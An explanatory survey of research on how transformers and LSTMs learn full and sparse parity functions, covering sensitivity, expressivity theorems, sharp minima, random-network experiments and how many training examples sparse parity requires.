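# How transformers learn parity and sparse parity: training set size, delayed generalisation, positional encodings and depth

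## Parity functions and the models trained on them

A parity function takes a string of bits and returns one of two values depending on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Engineers have long used it to detect transmission errors. The sender adds a bit that makes the number of ones even, so if the receiver counts an odd number, something was flipped in transmission. Machine learning researchers use parity as a test problem because the rule is simple to state but hard to learn from labelled examples: a neural network gets very little useful feedback until it has the rule almost right. Many of the recent experiments use small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

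### Full parity and sparse parity

Full parity, which some papers call standard parity, counts every bit. For a string x of n bits,

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) mod 2,

so the label is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. An (n, k)-sparse parity applies the same rule to a fixed set S of only k positions, the relevant bits, and ignores the other n − k. The learner sees strings with their labels and has to work out S. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, draw S at random from all sets of k positions. With n = 40 and k = 4 there are 91,390 such sets.

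*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) defines the same function using a hidden vector of zeros and ones that marks the relevant positions. The label is the inner product of that vector with the input, modulo 2. Half the positions are relevant, rounding up, so k grows with string length. Most other experiments keep k at three or four, so string lengths are not directly comparable between the two kinds of experiment.

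A second notation is more convenient for proofs. If we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, the parity over S becomes a product, χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all i in S. Each −1 flips the sign, so the product is +1 when an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 when an odd number are. Papers differ on which label means even and which means odd. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses +1 for even in full parity but for odd in sparse parity. The choice is harmless because swapping the labels doesn't change which bits are relevant.

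### A four-bit example

For example, a sparse parity on four-bit strings might depend only on bits 1 and 2. The string 1001 has a 1 and a 0 in those positions, so the number of ones is odd and the label is 1. In the product notation the string is −1, +1, +1, −1, and the first two entries multiply to −1, which again means odd. The final 1 affects only the full parity, which is 0 because the whole string contains two ones.

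A learner's guess may be only partly right. It might use bit 1 but miss bit 2, pair bit 1 with the wrong bit, or include both relevant bits and an irrelevant third. The table compares these guesses with the true label. Each row covers two strings because no column depends on bit 4.

| Bits 1–3 | True label (bits 1, 2) | Guess: bit 1 | Guess: bits 1, 3 | Guess: bits 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
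| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rows that match the label | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Each of these guesses is right exactly half the time. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 3 agrees with the label only when bit 2 equals bit 3, because bit 1 enters both the guess and the label and cancels out. Bits 2 and 3 are equal in half of all strings. In the ±1 notation, the correlation between a guess and the label is the average of their product. This equals 1 minus twice the error rate (O'Donnell, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*), so each of these guesses has zero correlation with the label.

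The same holds for any length and any two sets of positions. If every string is equally likely, then

average of χ_S(x) · χ_T(x) = 1 if S = T, and 0 otherwise.

Mathematicians call functions with this property orthogonal. O'Donnell's short proof follows the example. In the product of the two parities, a position that belongs to both S and T contributes its value squared, which is 1, so the product is a parity over the positions that belong to only one of the sets. If there is at least one such position, we can pair each string with the string that differs from it only at that position. The product has opposite signs on the two strings in each pair, so its average over all strings is 0.

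Barak and colleagues note that a learner who guesses a set of positions cannot tell from the guess's accuracy which positions are correct, unless the whole set is correct. This is why finding the relevant bits is computationally hard.

The statement needs qualifying, because a network can compute functions that are not parities. The pairing argument covers any function that ignores at least one relevant bit. Flipping that bit changes the label but not the function's output, so the correlation between them is zero. Only a function that depends on every relevant bit can do better than chance, and it can do so even if it combines the bits wrongly. In the four-bit example, "bit 1 or bit 2 or both" matches the label in three cases out of four.

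For most other rules, knowing only some of the relevant bits helps to predict the label. O'Donnell's expansion of the majority vote of three bits shows that it has a correlation of ½ with each bit, so a learner that has found one of the three can score 75%. Parity's difficulty also depends on the assumption that all strings are equally likely. If zeros were more common than ones, bit 1 alone would correlate with the label in the example, and a learner could find the relevant bits one at a time.

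### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. The average sensitivity over all strings measures how jagged the function is. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) writes this average equivalently as the sum, over positions, of the probability that flipping the bit there in a random string changes the output.

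Flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so full parity has sensitivity n at every string, the highest value possible. In a sparse parity, only flips of the k relevant bits change the label, so the sensitivity is k. In the four-bit example, 1001 changes its label if bit 1 or bit 2 flips, but not if bit 3 or bit 4 does. A function that copies one bit of the input has sensitivity 1. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the minimum, average and maximum sensitivity over strings are equal for each of these functions. For majority, sensitivity varies between strings, because a single flip can change the label only when the string is nearly balanced. Its average sensitivity grows only like the square root of n.

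On 40-bit strings, full parity has sensitivity 40, a sparse parity on four bits has sensitivity 4, and a function that labels each string by coin toss has sensitivity of about 20, because flipping a bit changes the label half the time. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide sensitivity by string length in their experiments, which turns these values into 1, 0.1 and about 0.5.

Sensitivity does not measure how hard it is to find the relevant bits. A four-bit parity has sensitivity 4 in both a 20-bit string, which has 4,845 possible sets of four bits, and a 100-bit string, which has nearly four million.

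### The transformer as a classifier

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, and in most of these experiments each bit is one token. Kövér and colleagues describe the computation step by step. The model represents each token by a vector, which is the sum of a part that depends on the symbol (0 or 1) and a positional encoding that depends on the token's position. Sparse parity requires the positional encoding. The strings 1000 and 0010 contain the same symbols, but if bits 1 and 2 are the relevant ones, their labels are 1 and 0 respectively. Attention by itself does not take order into account, so without positional information a classifier of this kind would have to give both strings the same label.

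Attention then moves information between positions. For each receiving position, the model scores every position in the string, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens at those positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A feed-forward layer, a small network that works on one position at a time, then transforms the result, and the model adds the output to the position's previous vector. Attention and the feed-forward layer together make up one transformer layer, and a deeper model has more of these layers.

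The model predicts the label from one extra token, the classification token, which carries no bit. Kövér and colleagues use an end-of-string symbol as this token and turn its final vector into a single number, whose sign decides the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a common variant in which the token is at the front and the last step gives a probability for each possible label.

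In principle, the four-bit example needs only one layer. The classification token can put about half of its attention weight on position 1 and half on position 2. The average it receives is then close to 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of the relevant bits are ones. The feed-forward layer has to map values near ½ to label 1 and values near 0 or 1 to label 0. The model has to learn both where to attend and how to map the average to the parity, and neither is useful without the other.

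Bhattamishra and colleagues train ordinary encoders with one to six layers, in which every token can attend to every other. Barak and colleagues use a single layer with 128 attention heads, in which only the classification token receives information. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the same architecture for a parity of three bits among 40. Paren uses a three-block GPT-style decoder, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and reads the label from the last position, which has access to the whole string.

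Papers usually compare transformers with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads the string one bit at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from step to step. Some papers also use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers that takes in the whole string at once.

### Fixed training sets, fresh samples and memorisation

All these models are trained in steps. Each step takes a batch of labelled strings, measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The experiments differ in where the batches come from.

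With a fixed training set, the experimenter draws a finite number of examples once and trains the model on them repeatedly. For parities of 40 bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues use 30,000 strings for training and a separate 10,000 for validation, which measures accuracy on strings the model has not trained on. In fresh-sample training, also called online training, every batch is new. Barak and colleagues obtain their main results this way, and Paren runs both versions side by side. Paren's standard training run has 10,000 steps with 256 strings each, or 2.56 million draws in total. At that length, a model trained on a fixed set of 8,000 examples sees each one about 320 times, whereas with fresh samples a long string will almost never appear twice.

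When each training step uses fresh samples, more steps also mean more examples. A fixed training set lets the two vary separately, which researchers need in order to measure how many distinct examples a model requires. A fixed set also makes memorisation possible, because a network with enough adjustable weights can fit the label of each training string individually without learning the rule that produced it. This is an extreme form of overfitting, which means doing well on the training data at the expense of new data.

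Parity makes memorisation easy to recognise. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, and a training set of 30,000 contains roughly one in 37 million of them, so the validation strings are practically certain to be new. Memorised labels are almost no help in predicting the labels of new strings, because even the most similar training string will usually differ from a new one in seven or eight places, and an odd number of flips among the relevant bits reverses the label. A model that has only memorised therefore scores about 50%. On a majority function, by contrast, a model that has learned a rough approximation of the rule might score 75% or 80%, and it would be hard to tell how much of the rule it had learned.

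A validation accuracy of 50% can also mean that the model has learned nothing, so it has to be read alongside the training accuracy. If both are near 50%, the model has not fitted even its training examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on a parity of four bits among 40, and the models memorised the training set, reaching 100% accuracy on it while validation accuracy stayed close to chance. A model that has memorised its examples may still generalise later. In some runs with transformers, validation accuracy catches up with training accuracy only after a long delay, which is known as grokking.

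## Why full parity is harder for transformers than sparse parity

### The comparison on 40-bit strings

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on full parity and four-bit sparse parity, using five datasets of 40-bit strings. They tuned depth, width and learning rate and reported the best accuracy on unseen strings. Transformers learned sparse parity but failed on full parity, where they struggled to fit even the training labels. LSTMs learned full parity across a range of settings, but on sparse parity they memorised the training data and failed to generalise.

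The difficulty of full parity must come from how the model processes the string, because every bit is relevant and the model has nothing to search for. A learner of the four-bit parity has to find the relevant bits, which would by itself make that task harder.

An LSTM reads one bit at a time, so it can compute full parity as a two-state automaton, storing one bit and flipping it whenever the next symbol is a 1. Sparse parity needs more states, because the automaton must also track its position to determine which bits to ignore. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that transformers are closer to circuits, which take in the whole string at once and for which sparse parity is easier than full parity. This would explain why the LSTM learned full parity and the transformer learned sparse parity.

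The contrast depends on length. Up to about 20 bits, both architectures learned both tasks.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also combined the two tasks in one dataset of 15,000 strings of 30 bits. If a string's first bit was 1, its label was the full parity, and if it was 0, its label was a parity of four bits. They trained two-layer LSTMs and transformers on this dataset. The LSTMs reached 100% training accuracy, but on new strings they scored close to 100% on full parity and 50% on sparse parity, so they had memorised the sparse examples. The transformers scored close to 100% on new sparse examples and 50% on full parity. Their training accuracy levelled off at about 75%, which is what a model gets if it is right on one half and guesses on the other, so they had not even memorised the full-parity examples. Because each model was trained on both tasks together, a poor choice of settings for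 one task is unlikely to explain the results.

The transformers' failure has three main candidate explanations. They may be unable to represent full parity. The parameter settings that compute it may be so sensitive to small changes that training cannot converge to them. Or those settings may occupy so little of the parameter space that training is unlikely to find them.

### What a transformer can represent

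In sparse parity with four relevant bits, a transformer can give each of them a quarter of its attention. The average that reaches the classification token is then 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and the label flips from each value to the next. In full parity on 40 bits, each bit gets a weight of 1/40, so one more 1 in the string raises the average by 0.025, and the feed-forward layer has to switch its answer 40 times as the average goes from 0 to 1. These steps get even smaller on longer strings, while the steps for four-bit parity stay at ¼.

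*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with hard attention can compute full parity at all lengths. Hard attention is a simplified version of attention in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. The proof shows that a small fraction of the bits can be fixed so that nearly every head attends to them. The output then depends on a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some free bit has no effect on the output, although flipping it changes the parity. The argument does not apply to sparse parity, because fixing the few relevant bits determines the label.

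Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, the ordinary weighted average. If the model's weights stay fixed as the string length n grows, the attention scores stay within fixed limits, and no position can receive more than a constant divided by n of the attention. Flipping one bit then changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n. The model may still classify every string correctly, but its predicted probabilities approach 50% as the string grows. A recurrent network avoids this problem because one flipped bit can reverse its whole memory.

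This second bound does not separate full parity from sparse parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, point out that it applies equally to FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of the string. For FIRST, they solve the problem by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length, which lets a head keep about half its weight on one position however long the string is. A model of a sparse parity can use the same scaling for a few positions. The scaling does not help with full parity, because the model needs information from all n bits and the attention weights must still sum to 1.

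Chiang and Cholak then showed that a transformer with soft attention can compute full parity after all. They wrote down the weights of a two-layer model by hand. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, attention gives every position equal weight, which yields the number of ones divided by the length.
2. The feed-forward layer at each position compares that number with the position's own number, also divided by the length. It produces a signal only at the position whose number equals the count of ones.
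3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The difference between them shows whether the signal came from an odd or an even position.

For the string 1001, the count is 2, so the signal appears at position 2 and the answer is "even". The symbol at position 2 makes no difference.

The model classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, but with the low confidence that Hahn had predicted. For strings of even length n, its logit has magnitude 2·tanh(c)/n², where the constant c sets how strongly the heads' attention is skewed towards odd or even positions. With c = 1 and n = 40, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5002.

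Layer normalisation, a standard step that divides each vector by the spread of its entries, can fix this. When the spread is tiny, the division magnifies small differences. Chiang and Cholak proved that this can make the model arbitrarily confident on inputs of any length. Their proof requires exact division, but in practice programmers add a small constant, ε, to the divisor for numerical stability, and Hahn's bound then applies again.

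Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer can compute full parity at all input lengths, with any fixed number of heads and any arithmetic precision. In a single layer, each attention head outputs a ratio of two expressions that are linear in the input bits. Everything after that has a fixed size, so the final answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, whose degree does not grow with n. A 2014 theorem by D. M. Kane limits the average sensitivity of such functions, which means that a one-layer transformer's average sensitivity is at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, far below the n of full parity. This limit is essentially the best possible, because a one-layer model can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is close to it.

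Together with Chiang and Cholak's model, this makes two layers the minimum. That model needs positional encodings that depend on the length of the string, which is unusual in practice. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that needs neither length-dependent encodings nor layer normalisation. It similarly counts the ones, attends to the position with that number, and checks whether that position is odd or even. To keep the counts small enough for this to work, it first splits the string into interleaved parts and computes their parities in parallel.

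Given these results, the failure at 40 bits is probably not due to transformers being unable to represent parity. All the impossibility theorems concern a fixed model whose input grows without limit. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some transformer classifies every shorter string perfectly. Chiang and Cholak's basic construction needs two layers and vectors with nine entries, while Bhattamishra and colleagues tried up to six layers and widths of up to 128.

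Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, and the same positional encodings, as their own solution to parity. These models did not learn parity even though a solution existed, and many other settings failed too.

### Steep minima

To see why, Chiang and Cholak started from their finished solution and varied the parameter that scales the count of ones. The model is perfect when this parameter is 1. On either side of 1, the loss oscillates so quickly that gradient descent would have difficulty returning to the solution even from nearby. The loss oscillates because the parameter shifts the position where the model produces its signal. If the parameter is 2% too large, a string with 50 ones produces its signal at position 51, and the answer flips from even to odd. If it is 4% too large, the signal is at position 52 and the answer is right again.

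Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function on long strings has the same weakness, so it is not just the result of an awkward hand-made design.

The first concerns layer normalisation. Since attention dilutes the effect of each bit, a sensitive model needs some way to magnify it again. It can use large weights, or it can let layer normalisation divide by a very small spread. Hahn and Rofin call the resulting magnification, multiplied over all layers, the blowup. They show that

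C × (average of blowup²) ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n,

where s is the average sensitivity of the function, H is the number of heads, and C is a quantity that grows with the size of the weights. For full parity s equals n, so the right-hand side keeps growing with length, roughly like √n. For a four-bit parity s stays at 4 and the right-hand side shrinks to zero. Longer strings thus force ever larger weights or ever more magnification on a model of full parity, and put no such demand on a model of a sparse one.

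The second step connects magnification to fragility. When the model divides by a very small number, a slight change to the parameters can change that number a great deal, and the magnification collapses. Hahn and Rofin measure this by sharpness, the average squared change in the model's output when someone nudges all its parameters by a tiny amount in a random direction. For a model with outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that on long strings the sharpness is at least

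s / n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the model),

provided the width is more than 12 times the number of layers. The ratio s/n is 1 for full parity at any length. A squared change of 1 is what one would get if the nudge turned every output into 0, which carries no information about the label. For a parity of k bits the ratio is k/n, which tends to zero as the string grows, so the theorem predicts no unavoidable sharpness.

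Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training transformers on full parity, majority, FIRST and the average of the bits, with strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for full parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other three functions. In 39 successful runs on full parity with 25-bit strings, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss fell, so the models seem to enter a narrow valley in the loss landscape when they learn the rule. When a model writes out the parity of each successive prefix instead of answering at once, every step has low sensitivity, and sharpness stays low even at around 300 bits.

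The successful runs at 25 bits show that the 20-bit limit in the earlier experiments is not fixed. But Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so their measurements describe the learned solutions but not how often training succeeds.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends this idea, starting from the observation that a function combining more bits needs larger weights and a feed-forward layer whose output oscillates more. These should increase the curvature of the loss around the solution.

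Of the three explanations, this one fits the 40-bit comparison best, because its central quantity, s/n, is ten times as large for full parity as for four-bit parity. However, the theorem describes the region around a solution for very long strings, and Hahn and Rofin say that it does not describe the course of training. A model might fail long before it gets near that steep region.

The shape of the loss around its minima does not fully determine how hard a function is to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows this for tree tensor networks, which, unlike transformers, combine their inputs in pairs up a binary tree. For full parity, these networks have no spurious local minima of minimum norm, which rules out one class of points where training could get stuck. Parities are still hard for gradient descent to learn, and further progress may be very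 difficult even when a network is halfway to the solution.

### The share of parameter space

The remaining explanation is that full parity may be rare among the functions a transformer can compute across all its possible weight settings. If a transformer with random, untrained weights almost never computes full parity, training that starts from random weights may be unlikely to reach a setting that does.

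Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the sensitivity of thousands of transformers and LSTMs with random weights. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs were much more varied. With the initialisations used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, with transformers somewhat lower. Under uniform sampling, the sensitivity of transformers divided by string length fell as strings grew, while that of LSTMs remained high even at 200 bits.

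They also looked for full parity on strings of five bits. There are about 4.3 billion functions on such strings, so one chosen at random would be parity less than once in two billion tries. About one in 30,000 of the 10 million small random LSTMs computed parity, but none of the 10 million random transformers did.

Bhattamishra and colleagues are not sure why random transformers behave this way, but they noticed that the attention in these models often resembles hard attention, concentrated on single positions. If so, Hahn's theorem on hard attention may be relevant as a description of typical random models, though not as a limit on every model.

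The preference for low sensitivity persists after training, at least on artificial data. In another experiment, transformers and LSTMs were trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they fitted every label. Many functions fit those labels, and the transformers consistently learned less sensitive ones than the LSTMs.

The standard argument for using random models to learn about trained ones is that training is roughly like drawing random models until one fits the training set. If so, among the functions that fit, training favours those that occupy the most parameter space. Experiments on other networks suggest that this is a fair approximation, but Bhattamishra and colleagues' own results show its limits. None of 10 million random transformers computed parity on five bits, yet trained transformers learned it on strings of up to 20 bits. Gradient descent evidently finds functions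 that random sampling would almost never produce.

Kövér and colleagues put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2026. They look at how many strings have sensitivity 0, which means that no single flip changes the model's answer. For a transformer with L layers and width D, whose parameters come at random from a bounded range, they prove that with probability 1 there are at least

n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

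such strings once the length n is large enough. This holds even when layer normalisation uses no stabilising constant, the case in which Chiang and Cholak's model is fully confident. Full parity has no strings of sensitivity 0. The parameter settings that compute it on arbitrarily long strings therefore have zero volume, in the same sense that a line has zero area. They can exist, but a random draw will miss them.

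Kövér and colleagues show that the theorem distinguishes transformers from random functions. A function that labels each string by coin toss has at least one string of sensitivity 0 with a probability of about 63%. For random transformers on long strings, the probability is 100%.

### The functions that transformers do learn

The theorem also rules out the four-bit parity and FIRST for long enough inputs because, like full parity, they have no strings of sensitivity 0. Yet transformers learned the four-bit parity at 40 bits, and in the experiments by Kövér and colleagues, every model trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly.

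| Function | Average sensitivity divided by length | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Result of training transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | 1 | None | Failure at 40 and 100 bits |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4/n | None | Success at 40 bits |
| FIRST | 1/n | None | Success at 100 bits |
| Majority | About 1/√n | Nearly all, on long strings | Success at 100 bits |

The theorem is consistent with the experiments because it rests on assumptions that they do not meet. The most important is that the model's size and the range of its parameters stay fixed while the string grows without limit. By a rough calculation, the exponent in the formula is 26.75 for a model with two layers and a width of 128, one of the sizes that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained. At 40 bits, the formula would then require far more strings than exist. The required number falls below the total number of strings, 2ⁿ,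 only at about 206 bits, so the bound cannot take effect for this model at shorter lengths.

Kövér and colleagues also set a stricter standard for success than a validation set does. A model must classify every string correctly and keep its output at least a fixed distance from the boundary between the two labels. A single string of sensitivity 0 makes it fail on a sparse parity. At 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees that the two-layer model has at least about 10⁸⁰ such strings, out of about 10³⁰¹ in total. The real number may be much higher, but a model could satisfy the theorem and still pass any test on randomly drawn strings. The analysis also treats positional encodings as given rather than as parameters, whereas many of the trained models learned theirs.

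Kövér and colleagues prove that, with the stabilising constant that real software uses, a fixed transformer of this kind can recognise a function on arbitrarily long strings, by the same standard, only if the function gives every string the same label. That excludes majority as well, which their transformers learned reliably at 100 bits. We therefore cannot use this result to predict which functions a transformer will learn at 40 bits.

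So the zero-volume theorem does not explain the difference between full and sparse parity. Hahn and Rofin's account explains this case better because the ratio in the table's second column differs between the two. The random-network experiments are consistent with their account, since they also show a preference for functions with low average sensitivity.

Sparse parities have low sensitivity, and Bhattamishra and colleagues ran the comparison because transformers prefer low-sensitivity functions. The two findings may be related, but they do not regard this preference as a direct explanation of why transformers learn sparse parities.

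Their other results also suggest that low sensitivity alone doesn't make sparse parity easy to learn. They could not get transformers to generalise well on 100-bit strings with five relevant bits. Sensitivity divided by length is 0.05 for this task, half its value for four relevant bits among 40, so by that measure it should have been easier. But the number of possible sets of relevant positions was larger, at about 75 million instead of 91,390. Kövér and colleagues likewise found that models trained on sparse parities of 5 to 50 bits among 100, with 10,000 examples, behaved much like those trained on full parity.

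Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested a variant of sparse parity in which they scattered a meaningless third symbol through the string, so that the five bits that determined the label were no longer at fixed positions. Transformers lost most of their advantage, and both architectures generalised only on sequences shorter than about 40 symbols.

LSTMs with the usual initialisation also start out with low sensitivity. Yet when they memorised sparse parities, they learned functions far more sensitive than the target, although a less sensitive function would have fitted the same labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues expected transformers to find the relevant bits through something like the gradual process that Barak and colleagues had described for simpler networks, but they could not explain exactly how, or why LSTMs fail to do the same.

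## How many examples sparse parity requires

The number of possible sets of relevant bits matters because the learner has to pick out the right one from labelled examples. With four relevant bits among 40, about 30 random examples are almost always enough to rule out every set but the right one. Finding that set can still take a lot of computation, and the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on this task needed more than 1,000 examples.

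### Counting the candidates

Each label is a single bit, so 16 labels can form only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, fewer than the 91,390 candidate sets. For any 16 strings, at least two candidates therefore give the same labels on all of them. With 17 labels there are 131,072 patterns, so 17 is the smallest number of examples that could be enough to tell all the candidates apart.

Random strings do almost as well as carefully chosen ones. A wrong candidate agrees with the true label on exactly half of all strings, so each random example rules out, on average, half of the wrong candidates that remain. After m examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 91,389 / 2ᵐ, which is about 0.7 after 17 examples, 0.09 after 20 and 0.0001 after 30.

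The same argument works for any n and k. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, the chance that any wrong candidate survives is at most δ once

m ≥ log₂ C(n, k) + log₂(1/δ).

C(n, k) lies between (n/k)ᵏ and nᵏ, so its logarithm is at most k log₂ n, and close to that when k is much smaller than n. This gives the usual rule that identifying the k relevant bits takes about k log n examples. When k is 4, doubling the string from 40 to 80 bits adds only about four examples.

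The count assumes that the learner considers only parities of k bits and has time to test them all, which takes a computer a fraction of a second at this size. For ten relevant bits among 1,000, 78 labels could in principle be enough, but the learner would have to test about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates.

### The work of finding the relevant bits

Testing every candidate takes work of order nᵏ. A theorem suggests that gradient descent needs a similar amount of work, even though it does not test candidates one by one. The theorem uses Michael Kearns's statistical query model, in which a learner chooses a function of the string and its label and receives the average of that function over all strings, with some error. The learner never sees individual examples. Gradient descent works in roughly this way, because each entry of the gradient is an average over a finite batch and is therefore noisy.

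A query is useful only if its average depends on which bits are relevant. If the query averages the label times some function g of the string, where g lies between −1 and 1, the result is the correlation between g and the hidden parity. Because parities are orthogonal, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. So g can have a correlation of magnitude 0.1 or more with at most 100 of the 91,390 candidates. If answers may be off by 0.1, the learner can receive the answer 0 whenever the hidden parity is one of the other candidates, and that answer rules out at most 100 candidates.

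At that error level, a learner could need about 900 queries to find the answer. For a constant error and fixed k, the number of queries required grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so Barak and colleagues give the bound as order nᵏ. With n = 40 and k = 4, nᵏ is 2.56 million. This is not a minimum number of training steps, because the bound leaves out constant factors and a single step computes an average for every weight in the network. The bound does show how quickly the work grows, since doubling the string length multiplies it by 16 but adds about four to the number of examples that determine the answer.

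A learner can use fewer queries if the answers are more precise, but that takes more examples per query. Barak and colleagues work this out for a single artificial neuron whose weights all start at 1. The first gradient is larger at the relevant bits than at the others, but only by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2), or about 0.004 in the 40-bit case. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting the difference takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 64,000 here. They also prove that a suitably initialised multilayer perceptron can identify the relevant bits in one step with a batch size of order nᵏ log n.

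### Gaussian elimination and noise

The statistical query bound does not apply to a learner that uses individual examples exactly. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 with n unknowns, one for each bit. An unknown is 1 if its bit is relevant and 0 otherwise, and the label is the sum of the unknowns at the positions where the string has a 1.

Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations, solves such a system. In the four-bit example where bits 1 and 2 are relevant, 1001 has label 1 and 0001 has label 0. Adding the two strings bit by bit modulo 2 gives 1000, and adding the labels gives 1, so bit 1 must be relevant.

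With 40 unknowns, the learner needs 40 independent equations, which usually takes a few more than 40 random examples. That is more than the counting argument requires, because the method doesn't use the fact that only four bits are relevant. But the work is only of order n³, or 64,000 elementary operations, and it stays the same however many bits are relevant, so full parity is no harder for this method than sparse parity.

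Wrong labels make this method unreliable, because adding equations also adds their errors. With 40 bits, each unknown is typically a sum of about 20 of the 40 labels. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a sum of 20 labels is right only 50.6% of the time. A learner could still try many different groups of 40 examples and check each solution on other examples, since about 1.5% of groups contain no errors. At 400 bits, that chance falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

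The same noise less than doubles the number of examples needed to determine the answer. A label that is wrong 10% of the time still carries about half a bit of information, so the minimum for 40-bit inputs rises from 17 examples to roughly 31. The difficulty is in computing the answer from those examples. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe learning noisy sparse parities inherently takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, even when errors are very rare. Nobody has proved this, but several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

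### What trained transformers needed

When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on 1,000 examples of the task with 40 bits, four of them relevant, every model overfitted. With 2,500 examples, transformers could learn the correct function in fewer than 10,000 steps. The batches contained 100 or 500 strings, so 10,000 steps would amount to 400 or 2,000 passes through the training set.

The threshold for these models is therefore between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, or about 60 to 150 times the theoretical minimum of 17. It depends on both the model and the task. LSTMs still memorised training sets of 40,000 examples, and the deepest transformers sometimes overfitted with 5,000 to 10,000.

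Bhattamishra and colleagues had no success on the task with 100 bits, five of them relevant. There, 27 labels could be enough to tell all the candidates apart, only ten more than in the smaller task, so the amount of information required can hardly explain the failure.

### Why the practical requirement is so much higher

One reason is that a transformer can represent many functions besides the 91,390 possible parities of four bits. Thirty examples rule out all but one of those parities, but an enormous number of other functions still fit the labels. The random-label experiment showed that transformers can fit 1,000 arbitrary labels on 40-bit strings, the same training set size and string length at which every model overfitted on sparse parity. At that size, a model can reach zero training error without learning the rule, and the labels then provide little signal for further learning.

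Small training sets also contain misleading patterns. In a sample of 1,000 strings, a wrong parity will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with the label, positive or negative, instead of zero. That is around eight times the 0.004 difference that the neuron in Barak and colleagues' proof would have to detect. Even with 2,500 examples, the chance correlations are about 0.02. The proof requires about 64,000 examples, so by that calculation 2,500 should be far too few. But the calculation uses only the first gradient of one neuron, and a real transformer has many units and thousands of steps in which to build on a weak signal.

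Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks can learn sparse parities from fixed training sets much smaller than nᵏ. The statistical query bound sets a minimum amount of computation, which a learner can reach by going through the same examples repeatedly.

A different estimate comes much closer to the observed threshold. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that the best achievable sample requirement for learning a parity of k relevant bits out of n is of order n^(k/2), as long as k is at least 2. For 40 bits and four relevant ones, this gives 1,600, which lies between the sizes of the training sets that failed and those that could succeed. The match may be partly luck, because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor that could easily be 3 or ⅓. For 100 bits and five relevant ones, it gives 100,000, more than three times the 30,000 strings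 in the main 40-bit experiments.

The same paper notes that larger models can often learn from fewer examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) studies this trade-off for multilayer perceptrons on fixed training sets. It interprets the statistical query bound as a limit on the combination of network size, data, training time and number of random attempts, so more of one can partly make up for less of another.

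Its theory and experiments show that wide networks need fewer examples when each neuron starts out connected to only a few input bits. If each neuron is connected to ten of the 40 bits, the chance that these include all four relevant ones is 210 in 91,390, or about one in 435. A network with 1,000 such neurons will probably contain at least one that does, and that neuron receives only six irrelevant bits instead of 36. Wider networks benefit because they cover more subsets of the bits at once. The result shows how a model could need fewer examples, but it does not establish how many the transformers above need, because ordinary transformers do not start with such sparse connections.

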